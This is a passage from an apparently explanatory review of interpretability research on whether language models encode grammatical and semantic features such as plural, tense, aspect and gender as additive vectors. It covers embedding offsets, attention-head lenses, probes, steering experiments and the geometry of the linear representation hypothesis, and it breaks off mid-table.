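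In a second version, they fed the sum into the model without any context and applied Patchscopes to the hidden states from each of the first ten layers. They counted a word as correct if at least one layer gave the right answer. The early layers of a language model normally assemble words from their pieces, and they might also repair an inexact sum. But ten attempts also give more chances of success than one.

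The table shows both scores, first for the sum itself and then after the early layers. Words outside the vocabulary are those the tokenizer splits into several tokens.

| | plural, in vocabulary | plural, outside | past, in vocabulary | past, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 92%, 96% | 30%, 56% | 71%, 81% | 9%, 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92%, 92% | 24%, 31% | 65%, 68% | 10%, 15% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 93%, 94% | 34%, 42% | 74%, 85% | 12%, 24% |

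One plural vector works for more than 90% of about 800 nouns in the vocabulary. The offsets for individual nouns may still differ a lot, because the model can recognize a word without receiving its exact vector. A past-tense vector works less often. The scores don't separate regular from irregular verbs, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from pairs like "go" and "went".

The drop is steep for words outside the vocabulary. These words were not part of the averages, so they are a better test of whether the offset generalizes. But the model has never received a single vector for such a word and has to write out several tokens from one, so a failure could come from this step rather than from the offset. Even so, Llama-3 directly recognized 30% of the plurals, about a thousand words for which it had no stored vector.

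Adding an average offset mostly fails for derivations such as "walk" to "walkable". Llama-3 recognized 31% of the derived words in its vocabulary and, rounded, 0% of the 31,400 outside it. It often wrote the base word instead. The in-vocabulary samples are very small, though. The "-ic" ending scored 100% there, but on only two words, and the average offset was computed from those same two words. Outside the vocabulary, "-ic" scored 4%.

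Reif and colleagues also ran the model with the sums in place of the original tokens. At the output, the logit of a composed word is

logit(w) = h · u(b) + the sum of h · u(t) over all transformations of w

where h is the final hidden state and each u is an unembedding vector. For a given h, past tense then multiplies the odds of "walked" against "walk" by the same factor as the odds of "jumped" against "jump". They removed about 10,000 tokens from Llama-3 and trained only the vectors for the transformations, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Its average score on nine benchmarks fell from 62.9 to 62.1. The result on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 66.5 to 58.2, while some other scores rose.

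The composed vocabulary in this experiment left out the derivations and any word that had failed the test after the early layers. Including the failed words lowered the average by about 1.6 points. The small loss therefore shows that sums are good enough for the words that passed. The later version, *Vocab Diet* (Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz, 2026), also uses composed vocabularies during pretraining and frees 10% to 40% of the vocabulary slots, compared with at most 10% in the 2025 version.

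Offsets are less consistent in models with larger English vocabularies. Llama 2 and Mistral have 8,000 to 10,000 English words as single tokens, and their offsets work well across words. Falcon 3 and Gemma 2 have about 40,000, and their offsets work less well. This effect of vocabulary size is stronger in models that use the same vectors for input and output. Reif and colleagues conclude that a model with room for more word forms tends to store each one separately. The models also differ in size and training data, so the vocabulary might not be the only cause.

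### Two transformations in one word

The formula for x(w) allows several transformations of the same word. For example, "Walked" would be "walk" plus the offsets for past tense and capitalization. Words like this would test whether two separately measured offsets add, but the 2025 results are grouped by single transformations and broader categories, with no separate score for words that need two.

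Other languages allow a better test, because many of their verbs mark both plural and past. Reif and colleagues tested Arabic, German, Russian and Spanish as well as English. For Spanish verbs, the model recognized 67% of the sums for words in its vocabulary and 35% of the sums for words outside it. However, they gave every combination of grammatical tags its own vector, so "hablaron" ("they spoke") is "hablar" plus one vector for past, third person and plural together. The sum would work just as well if that vector contained an interaction between past and plural.

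The offsets could answer the question with a little more arithmetic. Take the average offsets from the infinitive to four forms of the Spanish verb: "habla" ("he or she speaks"), "hablan" ("they speak"), "habló" ("he or she spoke") and "hablaron". The interaction term is

o(hablaron) − o(habló) − o(hablan) + o(habla)

If the average interaction term is short compared with o(hablan) − o(habla), plural and past are approximately separate terms in the sum for the average verb. It would also help to measure the interaction term's length for each verb, because interaction terms that point in different directions would cancel in the average.

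The English ending "-s" marks plural on nouns and singular on verbs, so "walks" can be either. Reif and colleagues gave these ambiguous forms their own vector, and Llama-3 recognized 87% of the resulting sums in its vocabulary.

Some linguists construct word vectors as sums instead of learning them. Chuang, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Vector Space Morphology with Linear Discriminative Learning*, modeled 27,258 forms of 462 Korean verbs, whose endings express tense, politeness and whether the sentence is a statement, question or command. They created a random vector for each verb stem and each grammatical value, and represented the meaning of each form as the sum of the vectors for its stem and grammatical values. A linear map from syllable pairs to these sums identified 99% of the forms correctly. This shows that a simple system can connect complex verb forms with additive meanings, but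 it isn't evidence that learned word vectors are additive, because Chuang and colleagues constructed the sums themselves.

### Separating meaning from spelling

Offsets between hidden states in later layers are harder to measure than offsets between embeddings, because a hidden state encodes much more than the word's meaning and grammar.

An analogy can fail even when every hidden state is an exact sum of features, because features other than the two that the analogy varies may not cancel. Suppose that "Athens" is the sum of directions for capital city, Greece and first letter A, and that "Greece" and "China" are each the sum of directions for the country and its first letter. Then "Athens" minus "Greece" plus "China" correctly gives capital city and China, but its first-letter part is A − G + C, while that of "Beijing" is B.

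Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used the model's attention heads to remove such irrelevant information. In Llama-2-7B, some heads, called token induction heads, copy the exact tokens of an earlier passage. Others, called concept induction heads, copy a word's meaning even if the wording changes. Feucht and colleagues combined each head's value and output maps into one matrix, then added the matrices of the 80 strongest concept heads to get a "concept lens". They made a "token lens" from the token heads in the same way.

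They then put each word after a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to", and took the hidden state at the word's last token. For analogies such as "Athens" minus "Greece" plus "China", the nearest word was correct in 47% of cases with the raw hidden states and in 80% after multiplying them by the concept lens. The 80% matched the model's accuracy when they gave it five examples and asked for the answer in text. The candidates included the input words but were limited to words in the same task, a much smaller set than the full vocabulary.

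The token lens is the better lens for "coding" minus "code" plus "dance". The project page for *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* gives an accuracy of about 80% with the token lens and about 30% with raw hidden states. In many of the remaining errors on such grammatical tasks, the result was one of the input words, as also happens with word2vec.

A lens is a linear map, so it acts on the interaction term just as it does on the four hidden states. When an analogy fails on the raw states but works after the lens, the lens has made the interaction term small compared with the distances between words. The hidden states can therefore be close to additive in the directions that one group of heads uses, even if they are far from additive overall. These directions are a small part of the space, since Feucht and colleagues could reduce the lenses to 256 of the model's 4,096 dimensions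 without losing accuracy.

Plural nouns worked with both lenses. This makes sense if "cows" differs from "cow" both in meaning (more than one animal) and in spelling (an extra "s"). The "plural verbs" category worked only with the token lens. Feucht and colleagues suggest that a verb's ending mostly reflects agreement with its subject and adds little to its meaning.

The name of that category is misleading, because it contains pairs like "search" and "searches", and "searches" is the singular form. In the token lens, the offset might mostly represent the ending "-s", which marks the plural in nouns but the singular in verbs. To test whether nouns and verbs share a plural direction, an experiment should therefore compare "cows" minus "cow" with "are" minus "is", or with verbs in a language that marks the plural by a different ending.

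The test's past-tense category has a similar problem. It pairs "jumping" with "jumped", so its offset is past minus present participle. In regular verbs this change also replaces "-ing" with "-ed", so a correct analogy can't separate the change in tense from the change in spelling unless the verbs are irregular.

### Past tense as an update to the hidden state

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, studied how GPT-2 Medium produces the past tense. They gave it prompts like "Today I abandon. Yesterday I abandoned. Today I abolish. Yesterday I". At each layer, they multiplied the hidden state by the unembedding matrix to see which token the model would predict if it stopped there.

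In the middle layers, the top prediction tends to be the present form, here "abolish". About two thirds of the way through the model, the prediction switches abruptly to "abolished". The switch usually comes from the output of the part of the model that processes each position separately. Merullo and colleagues tested whether the same output vector would also produce the past tense of other verbs.

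They took the vector from a single example and ran the model on prompts with no hint of tense. Each prompt repeated three random words followed by a verb, so the model would predict the verb again. In layers 18 to 23, they replaced the outputs of the position-wise parts with the vector. The rank of the correct past form among all tokens rose from about 7th to 3rd for regular verbs, and from about 6th to 3rd for irregular ones. (These ranks come from averaging reciprocals, which gives more weight to high ranks.)

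The improvement for irregular verbs suggests that the model has a past-tense update at this stage that doesn't depend on spelling, since a vector that only added "-ed" would not promote "went" over "go". However, the token lens worked best for grammatical analogies in Llama-2-7B.

However, the update is weak. It made the correct past form the top prediction in only 7.8% of cases, compared with 53.5% for a similar vector that capitalizes words and 21.3% for one that turns countries into their capital cities. It had no real effect on about a fifth of the verbs. The method may cause part of this weakness. A vector taken from one example includes whatever was specific to that verb and prompt, and replacing six layers' outputs also removes everything else those layers would have added. The same procedure had a smaller effect on past tense in GPT-J, a larger model.

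Merullo and colleagues found this mechanism only for relations with one correct answer per word, such as a verb and its past form. The model didn't need the mechanism when the answer already appeared in the prompt, because attention heads can copy it. Feucht and colleagues speculate that the vector for capitals is the same one their concept lens finds in "Athens" minus "Greece".

### A matrix in place of an offset

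Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, came to a different conclusion. They asked GPT-J for grammatical forms through a prompt with eight examples, and tried to predict its answer from the hidden state at the base word alone. Let s be that hidden state, taken from one of layers 3 to 9, and o the final hidden state from which the model predicts the answer. They compared three approximations of o:

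- a matrix alone, o ≈ Ws
- a matrix and a constant vector, o ≈ βWs + b, where β is a scale factor
- a constant vector alone, o ≈ s + b

Each entry of the matrix W is a derivative, averaged over several example words. It measures how much one coordinate of o changes when one coordinate of s changes slightly. An approximation counts as correct if it gives the same most likely token as the model.

Across 14 grammatical relations from BATS, multiplying by the matrix alone gave the correct answer 90% of the time, and multiplying by the matrix and adding a constant did so 95% of the time. For other relations, the two methods were correct 40% and 61% of the time. Neither adding only a constant nor adding the average difference between o and s reproduced the grammatical relations. A shorter paper by Xia and Kalita (2025), *Linear Decoding of Morphology Relations in Language Models*, presents this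 as evidence against the idea that a direction represents each concept, at least for derived forms like "fulfillment".

This doesn't necessarily contradict the plural and past offsets in *Vocab Diet*, because the two studies compare different pairs of vectors. Reif and colleagues subtract one token's embedding from another's, so both vectors come from the same stage of the model. Xia and Kalita go from a vector s at an early or middle layer to a vector o at the last layer. Suppose the layers in between double the verb's vector and add a fixed past-tense vector, so that o = 2s + past. Past tense is then a constant summand at the last layer, but o − s = s + past still varies with the verb, so adding a constant to s can't give the right result for all verbs.

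Multiplying by a matrix can have the same effect as adding an offset. If every verb's hidden state has the form (1, v), where only v depends on the verb, then the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (3, 1) turns it into (1, v + 3), adding 3 to the second coordinate of every verb. Real hidden states could have a shared component like this, perhaps one that marks the word as a verb. Whether W uses this component depends on whether the model computes the past form from it, which the experiment doesn't test. The matrix's success therefore doesn't show that the model represents grammar by multiplication instead of addition.

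The experiment shows that one fixed linear map accounts for most of the change from a base word to its inflected or derived form. This includes derivations, for which the offsets in *Vocab Diet* mostly failed. A matrix has many more adjustable numbers than an offset, about 16.8 million against 4,096 in a model with 4,096 dimensions, so it can fit relations in which the change depends on the word. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation for the map's success, because W is computed from the model's derivatives on a few examples and still works on new words.

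Xia and Kalita also tested plurals in other languages with Llama-7B. Across German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, the matrix alone was correct 56% of the time, and the matrix plus a constant vector 68%. For the typical colors of things, such as green for a leaf, the figures were 19% and 70%, and the constant vector alone reached 45%. They take this as a sign that colors rely mostly on addition, but a constant vector would get many answers right just by raising the logits of the few common colors.

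## Number, tense and aspect inside the layers

The stored vector for "keys" is the same in every sentence, so in "Yesterday the keys" information about the past can reach the hidden state at "keys" only inside the layers. Researchers have found directions for number and tense in these hidden states too, and they can change the verbs a model writes by moving the states along those directions. In one model, moving them along the number direction gives the verb the wrong number in most sentences. Changing tense also works well, but it often changes aspect (the difference between "walked" and "was walking") as well, even though the directions for tense and aspect are almost at right angles.

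### Why researchers change hidden states

A successful probe shows that a feature can be decoded from the hidden state, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, a researcher changes the hidden state at some layer and runs the remaining layers on the result. If moving the hidden state at "keys" toward singular makes the model predict "is" instead of "are", the later layers must be responding to something along that direction. The same kind of edit can test additivity. In an exact sum, replacing plural with singular leaves tense unchanged, so "were" should become "was" rather than "is".

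The probe used to make the change is a poor test of whether it worked, because the probe's output would indicate success whatever the later layers did. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) changes subject number in LLaMA and the much smaller Pythia-70M, and trains separate validation probes on sentences not used in the intervention. Its data also include the number of the last non-subject noun before the verb, such as "cabinets" in "The key to the cabinets", so it is possible to check whether changing the subject's number also changed the other noun's.

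### Reversing the subject's number

*Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (Hao and Linzen, 2023) provides one of the clearest results for number. It studies a version of BERT with 12 layers and 768 dimensions. BERT is an older transformer that fills in a blank using the words on both sides. A typical test sentence is "The author that the teachers admire ___ happy", and the model is correct if it gives "is" a higher probability than "are".

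To find directions for number, Hao and Linzen took 4,000 hidden states at the positions of subjects and trained a probe to separate singular from plural. The probe's weights, scaled to length 1, gave the first direction. They removed the component along it from every hidden state, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this to get up to eight directions b₁, …, b₈, all at right angles. They then changed a hidden state h to

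h − α(λ₁b₁ + … + λ₈b₈)

where each λ is the dot product of h with the matching direction. With α = 1, the new hidden state has no component along these directions, and with α = 2, it is the mirror image of the old one. The effect was largest at α = 5, which puts the hidden state four times as far out on the opposite side. Smaller values of α and fewer directions gave the same pattern with weaker effects.

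If the change only erased number, the model would guess and be right about half the time, whereas if it reversed number, accuracy would fall toward zero.

| what they changed | correct verbs |
|---|---|
| nothing | 91.7% |
| layer 8, subject position only | 57.5% |
| layer 8, all positions | 15.4% |
| layer 12, with directions found at the verb's position | 7.6% |

This effect is much larger than in earlier work. In the study that supplied the test sentences, no change exceeded 35 percentage points.

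The position that matters depends on the sentence. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" shows that the subject is singular, and changing the hidden state at that word in any early layer brings accuracy close to zero. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", "admires" is also singular. Changing the hidden state at "author", or at both "author" and "admires", then has no effect, so BERT must also have copied the information to other positions.

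In layers 10 to 12, interventions using directions found at the subject fail, even when Hao and Linzen change every position, but those using directions found at the verb's position succeed. A failed intervention is therefore weak evidence that a layer has no linear code for number, since the researchers may have looked for the direction at the wrong position.

Hao and Linzen also applied the change to words other than nouns and verbs. The model predicted those words no worse than before, whereas the same change along eight random directions multiplied its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts words, by 52.8 on average. Part of this difference follows from the formula, because the size of the change depends on the λ values, which may be near zero for a word like "happy". The comparison shows that the number directions hold little else that the model needs to predict such words,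 but it doesn't show that the other features of "author" survive when its number changes.

Eight directions is a lot for a feature with two values. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) assigns a concept with n values a subspace of n − 1 dimensions, which would be a single direction for number. Hao and Linzen may have needed more because they used probe weights, which are reading vectors, and moving along a reading vector can miss part of what the model wrote into its activations.

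The verbs in this test were always "is" and "are", so we can't tell whether the same directions would turn "was" into "were". Work on newer models leaves the same question open. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), one of the two most important features for choosing a verb form is high for plural subjects and low for singular ones. The tokens whose logits it raises most include "são", "sont" and "hanno", which are present-tense verbs meaning "they are" or "they have" in Portuguese, French and Italian. If the feature encodes only number, it should raise past forms such as the French "étaient" ("they were") over their singular counterparts by a similar amount.

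Single directions can also control other grammatical choices. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) reports that steering along one direction for the sound of the upcoming word can reverse the choice between "a" and "an", with a highest reversal rate of 84% to 90%, depending on the model.

### Features shared across languages

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for number, tense and gender in 23 languages. They used Llama-3-8B, whose training text is more than 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, a model built for those 23 languages. At layer 16 of each model, they trained a sparse autoencoder, which approximates every hidden state as a constant vector plus a weighted sum of feature directions, with most weights at zero. The method therefore assumes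 that features add together, and whatever doesn't fit is left in an error term.

Brinkmann and colleagues also trained a probe for each concept in each language, and picked the 32 autoencoder features with the largest estimated effect on that probe. For a single concept, up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender. When they removed every feature that at least two languages shared, the average accuracy of Llama's probes fell to 61%, near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it almost as much, to 64%.

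Features for different concepts overlap less, with an average overlap of 13.9%. Brinkmann and colleagues single out one exception, singular and masculine, which share 40.6% of their features. French "il" ("he") is both singular and masculine, and changing either one changes the word. Some of the shared features might respond to the combination, which would make them act as interaction terms. The same could happen with plural and past in Spanish, where the ending of "hablaron" marks both, but they don't give a separate figure for that pair.

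To test whether the models use these features, they had Llama translate sentences between English, French, German and Turkish while they held one feature at a multiple of its highest natural value. They made the change only at the last position before each new token. Changing a single feature was often enough to change the tense, number or gender of the translation, but for some concepts it often had no such effect. Their examples for number include "The parents near the cars", followed by "were", and "The parent near the cars", followed by "was", so number features can be tested on past-tense verbs too. Nobody has yet used these sentences to compare the plural vectors in the past and present tenses.

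The outputs of the probes for the other concepts rarely changed, as one would expect if the features are summed. However, Brinkmann and colleagues had to make the features much stronger than they ever are naturally and adjust the strength for each concept and language. Too much strength made the model repeat the same token indefinitely. Some features with a large effect on a probe also had little effect on the text the model generated.

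### Tense and aspect as two axes

A model may have to work out a verb's tense from the rest of the sentence, such as from a date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) located a small subspace in the open model OLMo2-7B that holds the year and helps determine the verb's tense. The test was to swap the part of the hidden state in that subspace between sentences with different years and check whether the tense changed accordingly.

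Tense also combines with aspect, which describes whether an event is finished or still going on. In English, three tenses and four aspects give twelve forms:

| | present | past | future |
|---|---|---|---|
| simple | walks | walked | will walk |
| progressive | is walking | was walking | will be walking |
| perfect | has walked | had walked | will have walked |
| perfect progressive | has been walking | had been walking | will have been walking |

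Nearly every English verb has all twelve combinations of tense and aspect, so these two features are much easier to study together than past and plural, which English combines only in "were". Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, studied these combinations in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

Klerings and colleagues used 1,543 labeled sentences, each with a single combination of tense and aspect. Of these, 692 came from an existing collection of annotated text, and GPT-4o wrote the rest, mostly to fill in the rarer combinations. A probe could therefore learn to recognize GPT-4o's style instead of, say, the future perfect. This is less of a worry because they tested their probes on 281 sentences from another source.

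For each sentence, they summed the hidden states of all N tokens, divided the sum by √N, and trained probes on the result. The table gives the F1 score at the best layer. F1 penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, and is 1 for a perfect probe.

| | tense | aspect | combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

Scores for tense and aspect were already above 0.9 at the embedding layer, before the model had processed the sentence. This is expected, because a sum of embeddings shows which words are present, and a word like "will" or "had" largely reveals the tense or aspect.

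The probe for combinations had twelve possible labels and scored 92% or 93%. If we treat the scores as rough accuracies, using the separate tense and aspect probes together would give the right combination about 98% of the time. The combination probe probably did worse because there were few training examples for each label. All twelve forms were in the data, so we can't tell from the scores whether a probe for past tense would work on a combination that was missing from its training data.

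Klerings and colleagues then estimated a direction for each value of tense and aspect. For past tense, let m be the average hidden state of the past-tense sentences and C their covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. The direction is

d = C⁺m, scaled to length 1

where C⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix doesn't have one. Multiplying by C⁺ gives less weight to directions in which past-tense sentences differ a lot from one another, for instance because they are about different topics. This makes d more like a reading vector than a writing vector. Finally, they multiplied d by its dot product with m, so that the length of the vector reflects the strength of the feature.

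Projecting the embedding-layer states of Qwen onto the three tense vectors separated the sentences into three clusters, and differences between tenses accounted for 72% of the variance in the projection. The corresponding figure for aspect was 70%. In Llama, the figures were 63% for tense and 62% for aspect.

To compare tense with aspect, they took the difference between the future and past vectors as the tense axis and the difference between the progressive and perfect vectors as the aspect axis. In layer 7 of Llama, the cosine between the two axes was 0.02, an angle of about 89°. They concluded that the model represents tense and aspect independently.

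A single tense axis is a simplification, though. Klerings and colleagues assume that the differences between any two tenses lie along the same line, but they also report that the vectors for past, present and future are roughly orthogonal. If those vectors are orthogonal and equally long, future minus past and present minus past are 60° apart. The cosine of 0.02 therefore applies to one pair of contrasts. Averaged over all pairs, at the layers where steering worked best, the cosine was 0.045 in Llama and 0.118 in Qwen.

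### Steering tense and aspect

Steering means adding a direction to the hidden state while the model writes. Klerings and colleagues added αd to the last position at a single layer, each time the model produced a token. They used three tasks:

- writing any sentence, in response to one of 83 prompts such as "Generate a single sentence:"
- repeating a sentence after two examples of repetition
- changing the tense or aspect of a sentence after two examples of the change.

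They fed the resulting text back into the unmodified model and used the probes to identify its tense and aspect. An output counted as a success if it had the intended tense or aspect, contained a verb, and didn't repeat itself too much.

On open-ended sentences, steering toward a tense succeeded 94% of the time in Llama and 96% in Qwen, while steering toward an aspect succeeded 66% and 51% of the time. The two tasks with examples were harder because the examples show one form while the steering pushes toward another. Success rates on those tasks ranged from 18% for aspect in both models to 73% for tense in Qwen. These are the best results from a search over all layers and many values of α, so a setting chosen in advance would probably do worse.

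Some individual results look as if one summand was replaced and the others stayed the same. Qwen's "He has earned a six figure salary" became "He is earning a six figure salary", which changes the aspect but keeps the tense. When Llama was supposed to repeat "He has thought about this", steering toward the past gave "He had not thought about anything else", which has the right tense and keeps the perfect aspect but means something different.

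To measure such side effects on grammar, Klerings and colleagues defined selectivity as the share of all outputs in which steering changed one feature as intended, such as tense, and left the other, such as aspect, unchanged. They report that selectivity was below 50% on average and that steering one feature often changed both. Failing to change the tense also lowers selectivity, so readers need the success rate to interpret it. For example, if steering succeeded in 94% of cases and selectivity was 47%, the aspect would have stayed the same in half of the successes.

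This seems to contradict Brinkmann and colleagues, who found that side effects were rare, but the two studies define selectivity differently. Brinkmann and colleagues count every output in which the other features stayed the same, even if the intervention did nothing. Suppose steering changes the tense in 60 of 100 sentences, 45 of those 60 keep their aspect, and the other 40 sentences don't change at all. Selectivity is then 85% by this definition and 45% by the stricter one, which also requires the tense to change. The tasks differ too, since a translation has to keep the content of the original, while an open-ended sentence can be about anything.

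Steering often changed the topic of open-ended sentences. Without steering, Llama responded to one prompt with "The sun is shining brightly in the sky". Steering toward the past gave "The sun was shining brightly on the day of the wedding", but steering toward the present gave a sentence about a 25-year-old student, even though the original was already in the present. BERTScore measures similarity in meaning, with 1 for identical texts. Steered and unsteered outputs scored 0.56 for open-ended sentences, 0.69 for repetition and 0.77 for changing the form. A change of topic can easily change the aspect too, so some of the lost selectivity may have little to do with how the model stores tense.

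The strength of the steering is another likely cause. The best values of α were 5 to 25 in Llama and at least 100 in Qwen, whose hidden states have much larger norms. If the tense direction has a cosine of 0.118 with an aspect direction, the average for the contrasts in Qwen, then steering tense at α = 200 moves the hidden state by 200 × 0.118 ≈ 24 along the aspect direction. The natural strength of either feature in Qwen, measured as an average projection, stays below 16 at every layer. Strong steering can therefore change the aspect even when the overlap is small. In one case, steering aspect in Qwen's open-ended sentences made the text itself break down and raised its perplexity more than two hundredfold.

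The timing of steering also matters. In a small case study with three sentences per task, steering worked best just before the model wrote the verb, where it changed "It is snowing" to "It was snowing". Steering only at the first token of the verb had no effect, and steering the last position throughout generation produced a different sentence, beginning "It was a day".

Klerings and colleagues also tried subtracting the direction of the original tense while adding the new one. This lowered the success rate by 4% on average in Llama and 12.5% in Qwen, and it reduced selectivity. Removing only the part of the hidden state that lay along the old direction mostly avoided these losses, but worked no better than adding the new direction alone. They note that removing the old direction should have helped if the two were orthogonal, so the directions "may not be fully independent". Their conclusion,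 however, attributes the same result to the directions being nearly orthogonal. The doubt about independence concerns pairs of tenses, such as past and present, but the low selectivity raises a similar doubt about tense and aspect.

If features simply added, a researcher could change two at once by adding both vectors. After "The dog", for example, adding the plural and past vectors should move the prediction from "is" to "were". Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) tried combining vectors for languages and styles of behavior, rather than number and tense, in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*. They got better results when trained gates adjusted the strength of each vector to the current hidden state and the other interventions than when the strengths stayed constant. That suggests the effects of steering vectors don't simply add, although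 the vectors themselves might still add in ordinary text, where their strengths are natural.

### What a right angle proves

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 1/√d. Llama's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so the standard deviation is about 1/64, or 0.016. About one in five pairs of random directions would have a cosine further from zero than the 0.02 between tense and aspect. We would expect this result if the model kept tense and aspect apart, but also if the two axes had nothing to do with either feature.

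The averages over all contrasts are about three times this baseline's typical value in Llama and seven times in Qwen, which has 3,584 dimensions, so the tense and aspect axes overlap more than random directions would. The overlap may not mean that the two features are related, because hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, and vectors estimated from them tend to share those directions. A better baseline would come from assigning the labels to the sentences at random and estimating the directions again in the same way.

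In *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, Golechha and Nandi (2024) ran a similar test on the work by Kiho Park and colleagues from which Klerings and colleagues took their formula. Park's group had applied the formula to Gemma's unembedding vectors, which have 2,048 dimensions, and found that categories such as kinds of animals gave orthogonal vectors and formed clusters at the corners of a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions). Golechha and Nandi ran the same code on emotions and on five made-up categories of about a hundred unrelated words each. The made-up categories also produced orthogonal vectors and simplices, and so did joy and sadness, which one would expect to point in opposite directions.

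Park replied that the plot for joy and sadness didn't use an estimated vector for joy. When both vectors were estimated, their cosine was 0.22, so they were not orthogonal. Park's group also added controls with shuffled words, and in one of these the right angles disappeared for the shuffled version but remained for the real categories. But a follow-up, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and Nandi, 2024), found the same geometry in random, untrained unembedding vectors after the linear rescaling that Park's method applies first. Klerings and colleagues found their clusters for tense and aspect in hidden states of whole sentences, so the criticism doesn't apply exactly, but the clusters are still weak evidence without a similar control.

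Errors in the estimates can also make vectors look closer to perpendicular than they are. Suppose the true cosine between two vectors is 0.5, and each estimate contains an independent random error as long as the vector itself. The dot product stays about the same, but each estimate is about √2 times as long as the true vector, so the measured cosine is only about 0.25. Errors of this size are quite possible, because it is hard to estimate a covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions from at most 1,543 sentences.

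Orthogonal directions do keep each feature out of a dot product with the other's direction, but as *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) points out, that doesn't make the features causally independent in the model. It also doesn't make them additive. Suppose the four forms of "be" are

is = (0, 0, 1)  
are = (1, 0, −1)  
was = (0, 1, −1)  
were = (1, 1, 1)

The difference between plural and singular is (1, 0, −2) in the present and (1, 0, 2) in the past, so the average plural vector is (1, 0, 0). Similarly, the average past vector is (0, 1, 0). These two average vectors are orthogonal, but the interaction term is (0, 0, 4), four times as long as either.

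Other measurements would reveal the problem in this code. Adding the average plural vector to "was" gives (1, 1, −1), which is closer to "are" than to "were", so steering number doesn't reliably preserve tense. A plural detector trained on "is" and "are" also misclassifies both past forms, because it relies on the third coordinate, which has the opposite meaning in the past tense. Steering that preserves other features, detectors that transfer to unseen combinations, and a small interaction term are therefore much better evidence for a sum than a right angle is.

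For tense and aspect, only the preservation of other features has been measured so far, and the results are mixed. The sentences that Klerings and colleagues collected would be enough to try the other two. A researcher could leave out every sentence with "had", train a past-tense probe on forms like "walked" and "was walking", and test it on "had walked" and "had been walking". The grid of twelve forms also has six independent interaction terms, one of which is

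x(was walking) − x(is walking) − x(had walked) + x(has walked)

where each x is an average over many sentences. Comparing its length with that of x(was walking) − x(is walking), and with the length it has when the labels are shuffled, would show how much of the past-tense vector depends on aspect.

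## Semantic features that combine by addition

Semantic features also combine by addition, though only approximately. A change of gender or language shifts the vectors of many words in a similar direction, and the vector for "red ball" is close to the sum of the vectors for "red" and "ball". But the fit is looser than the usual similarity scores suggest. In one test on sentences, a sum of concept vectors had 56% to 65% less error with the correct concept labels than with shuffled ones.

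### Concepts as pairs of words

If gender is a separate term in the sum, "queen" minus "king" equals "woman" minus "man". Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) generalized this into a definition for unembedding vectors in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They define a concept by pairs of words that differ in only one respect, such as "king" and "queen" or "actor" and "actress". The concept has a linear representation if the difference vectors of all its pairs point in the same direction.

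Like the parallelism score, this definition ignores differences in length, so a concept can pass even if the interaction term isn't zero.

A single pair of words also doesn't identify a concept. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* points out that "king" and "queen" could equally stand for words starting with "k" and words starting with "q", or for neighboring playing cards. Only the other pairs show that the concept is gender.

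Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if each can change without the other. Gender and language are separable because all four combinations exist: "king", "queen", and the French "roi" and "reine". Number and tense are also separable. The changes from English to French and from English to Russian are not, because a word can't undergo both at once.

### Which concepts passed in LLaMA-2

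Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, using a set of word pairs for each. The concepts covered grammar, gender, capitalization, countries and capitals, word frequency and four pairs of languages. Both words in a pair had to be single tokens, which excluded words like "princess" ("prin" plus "cess"). Plural nouns had 63 pairs, past tense had 47, and gender had only 11.

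For each pair, they averaged the differences of all the other pairs and measured how far that pair's own difference extended along the average. They did the same for 100,000 random word pairs. For 26 concepts, the real pairs extended much further than the random ones. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats". This is not very surprising, because the step from a bus to its seats probably has little in common with the step from a tree to its leaves.

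Offsets need only a small shared component to pass this test. In word2vec, the plural offsets of two nouns have an average cosine of about 0.05, and they would pass too. Each offset would have a cosine of about 0.2 with the average of 62 others, compared with about 0.06 for typical random directions in 300 dimensions.

The method works only for concepts with a natural contrast, like male and female. Park et al., in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended it to concepts without one, such as being an animal, and estimated vectors for more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3.

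### Why the inner product changes the angles

An inner product is a rule that turns two vectors into a number, and it determines lengths and angles. The dot product is the usual choice, but training a language model doesn't single it out. The table shows two versions of a model with four words:

| | version 1 | version 2 | logit in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| hidden state | (2, 3) | (2, 1) | |
| king | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
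| queen | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 |
| roi | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 3 |
| reine | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 5 |

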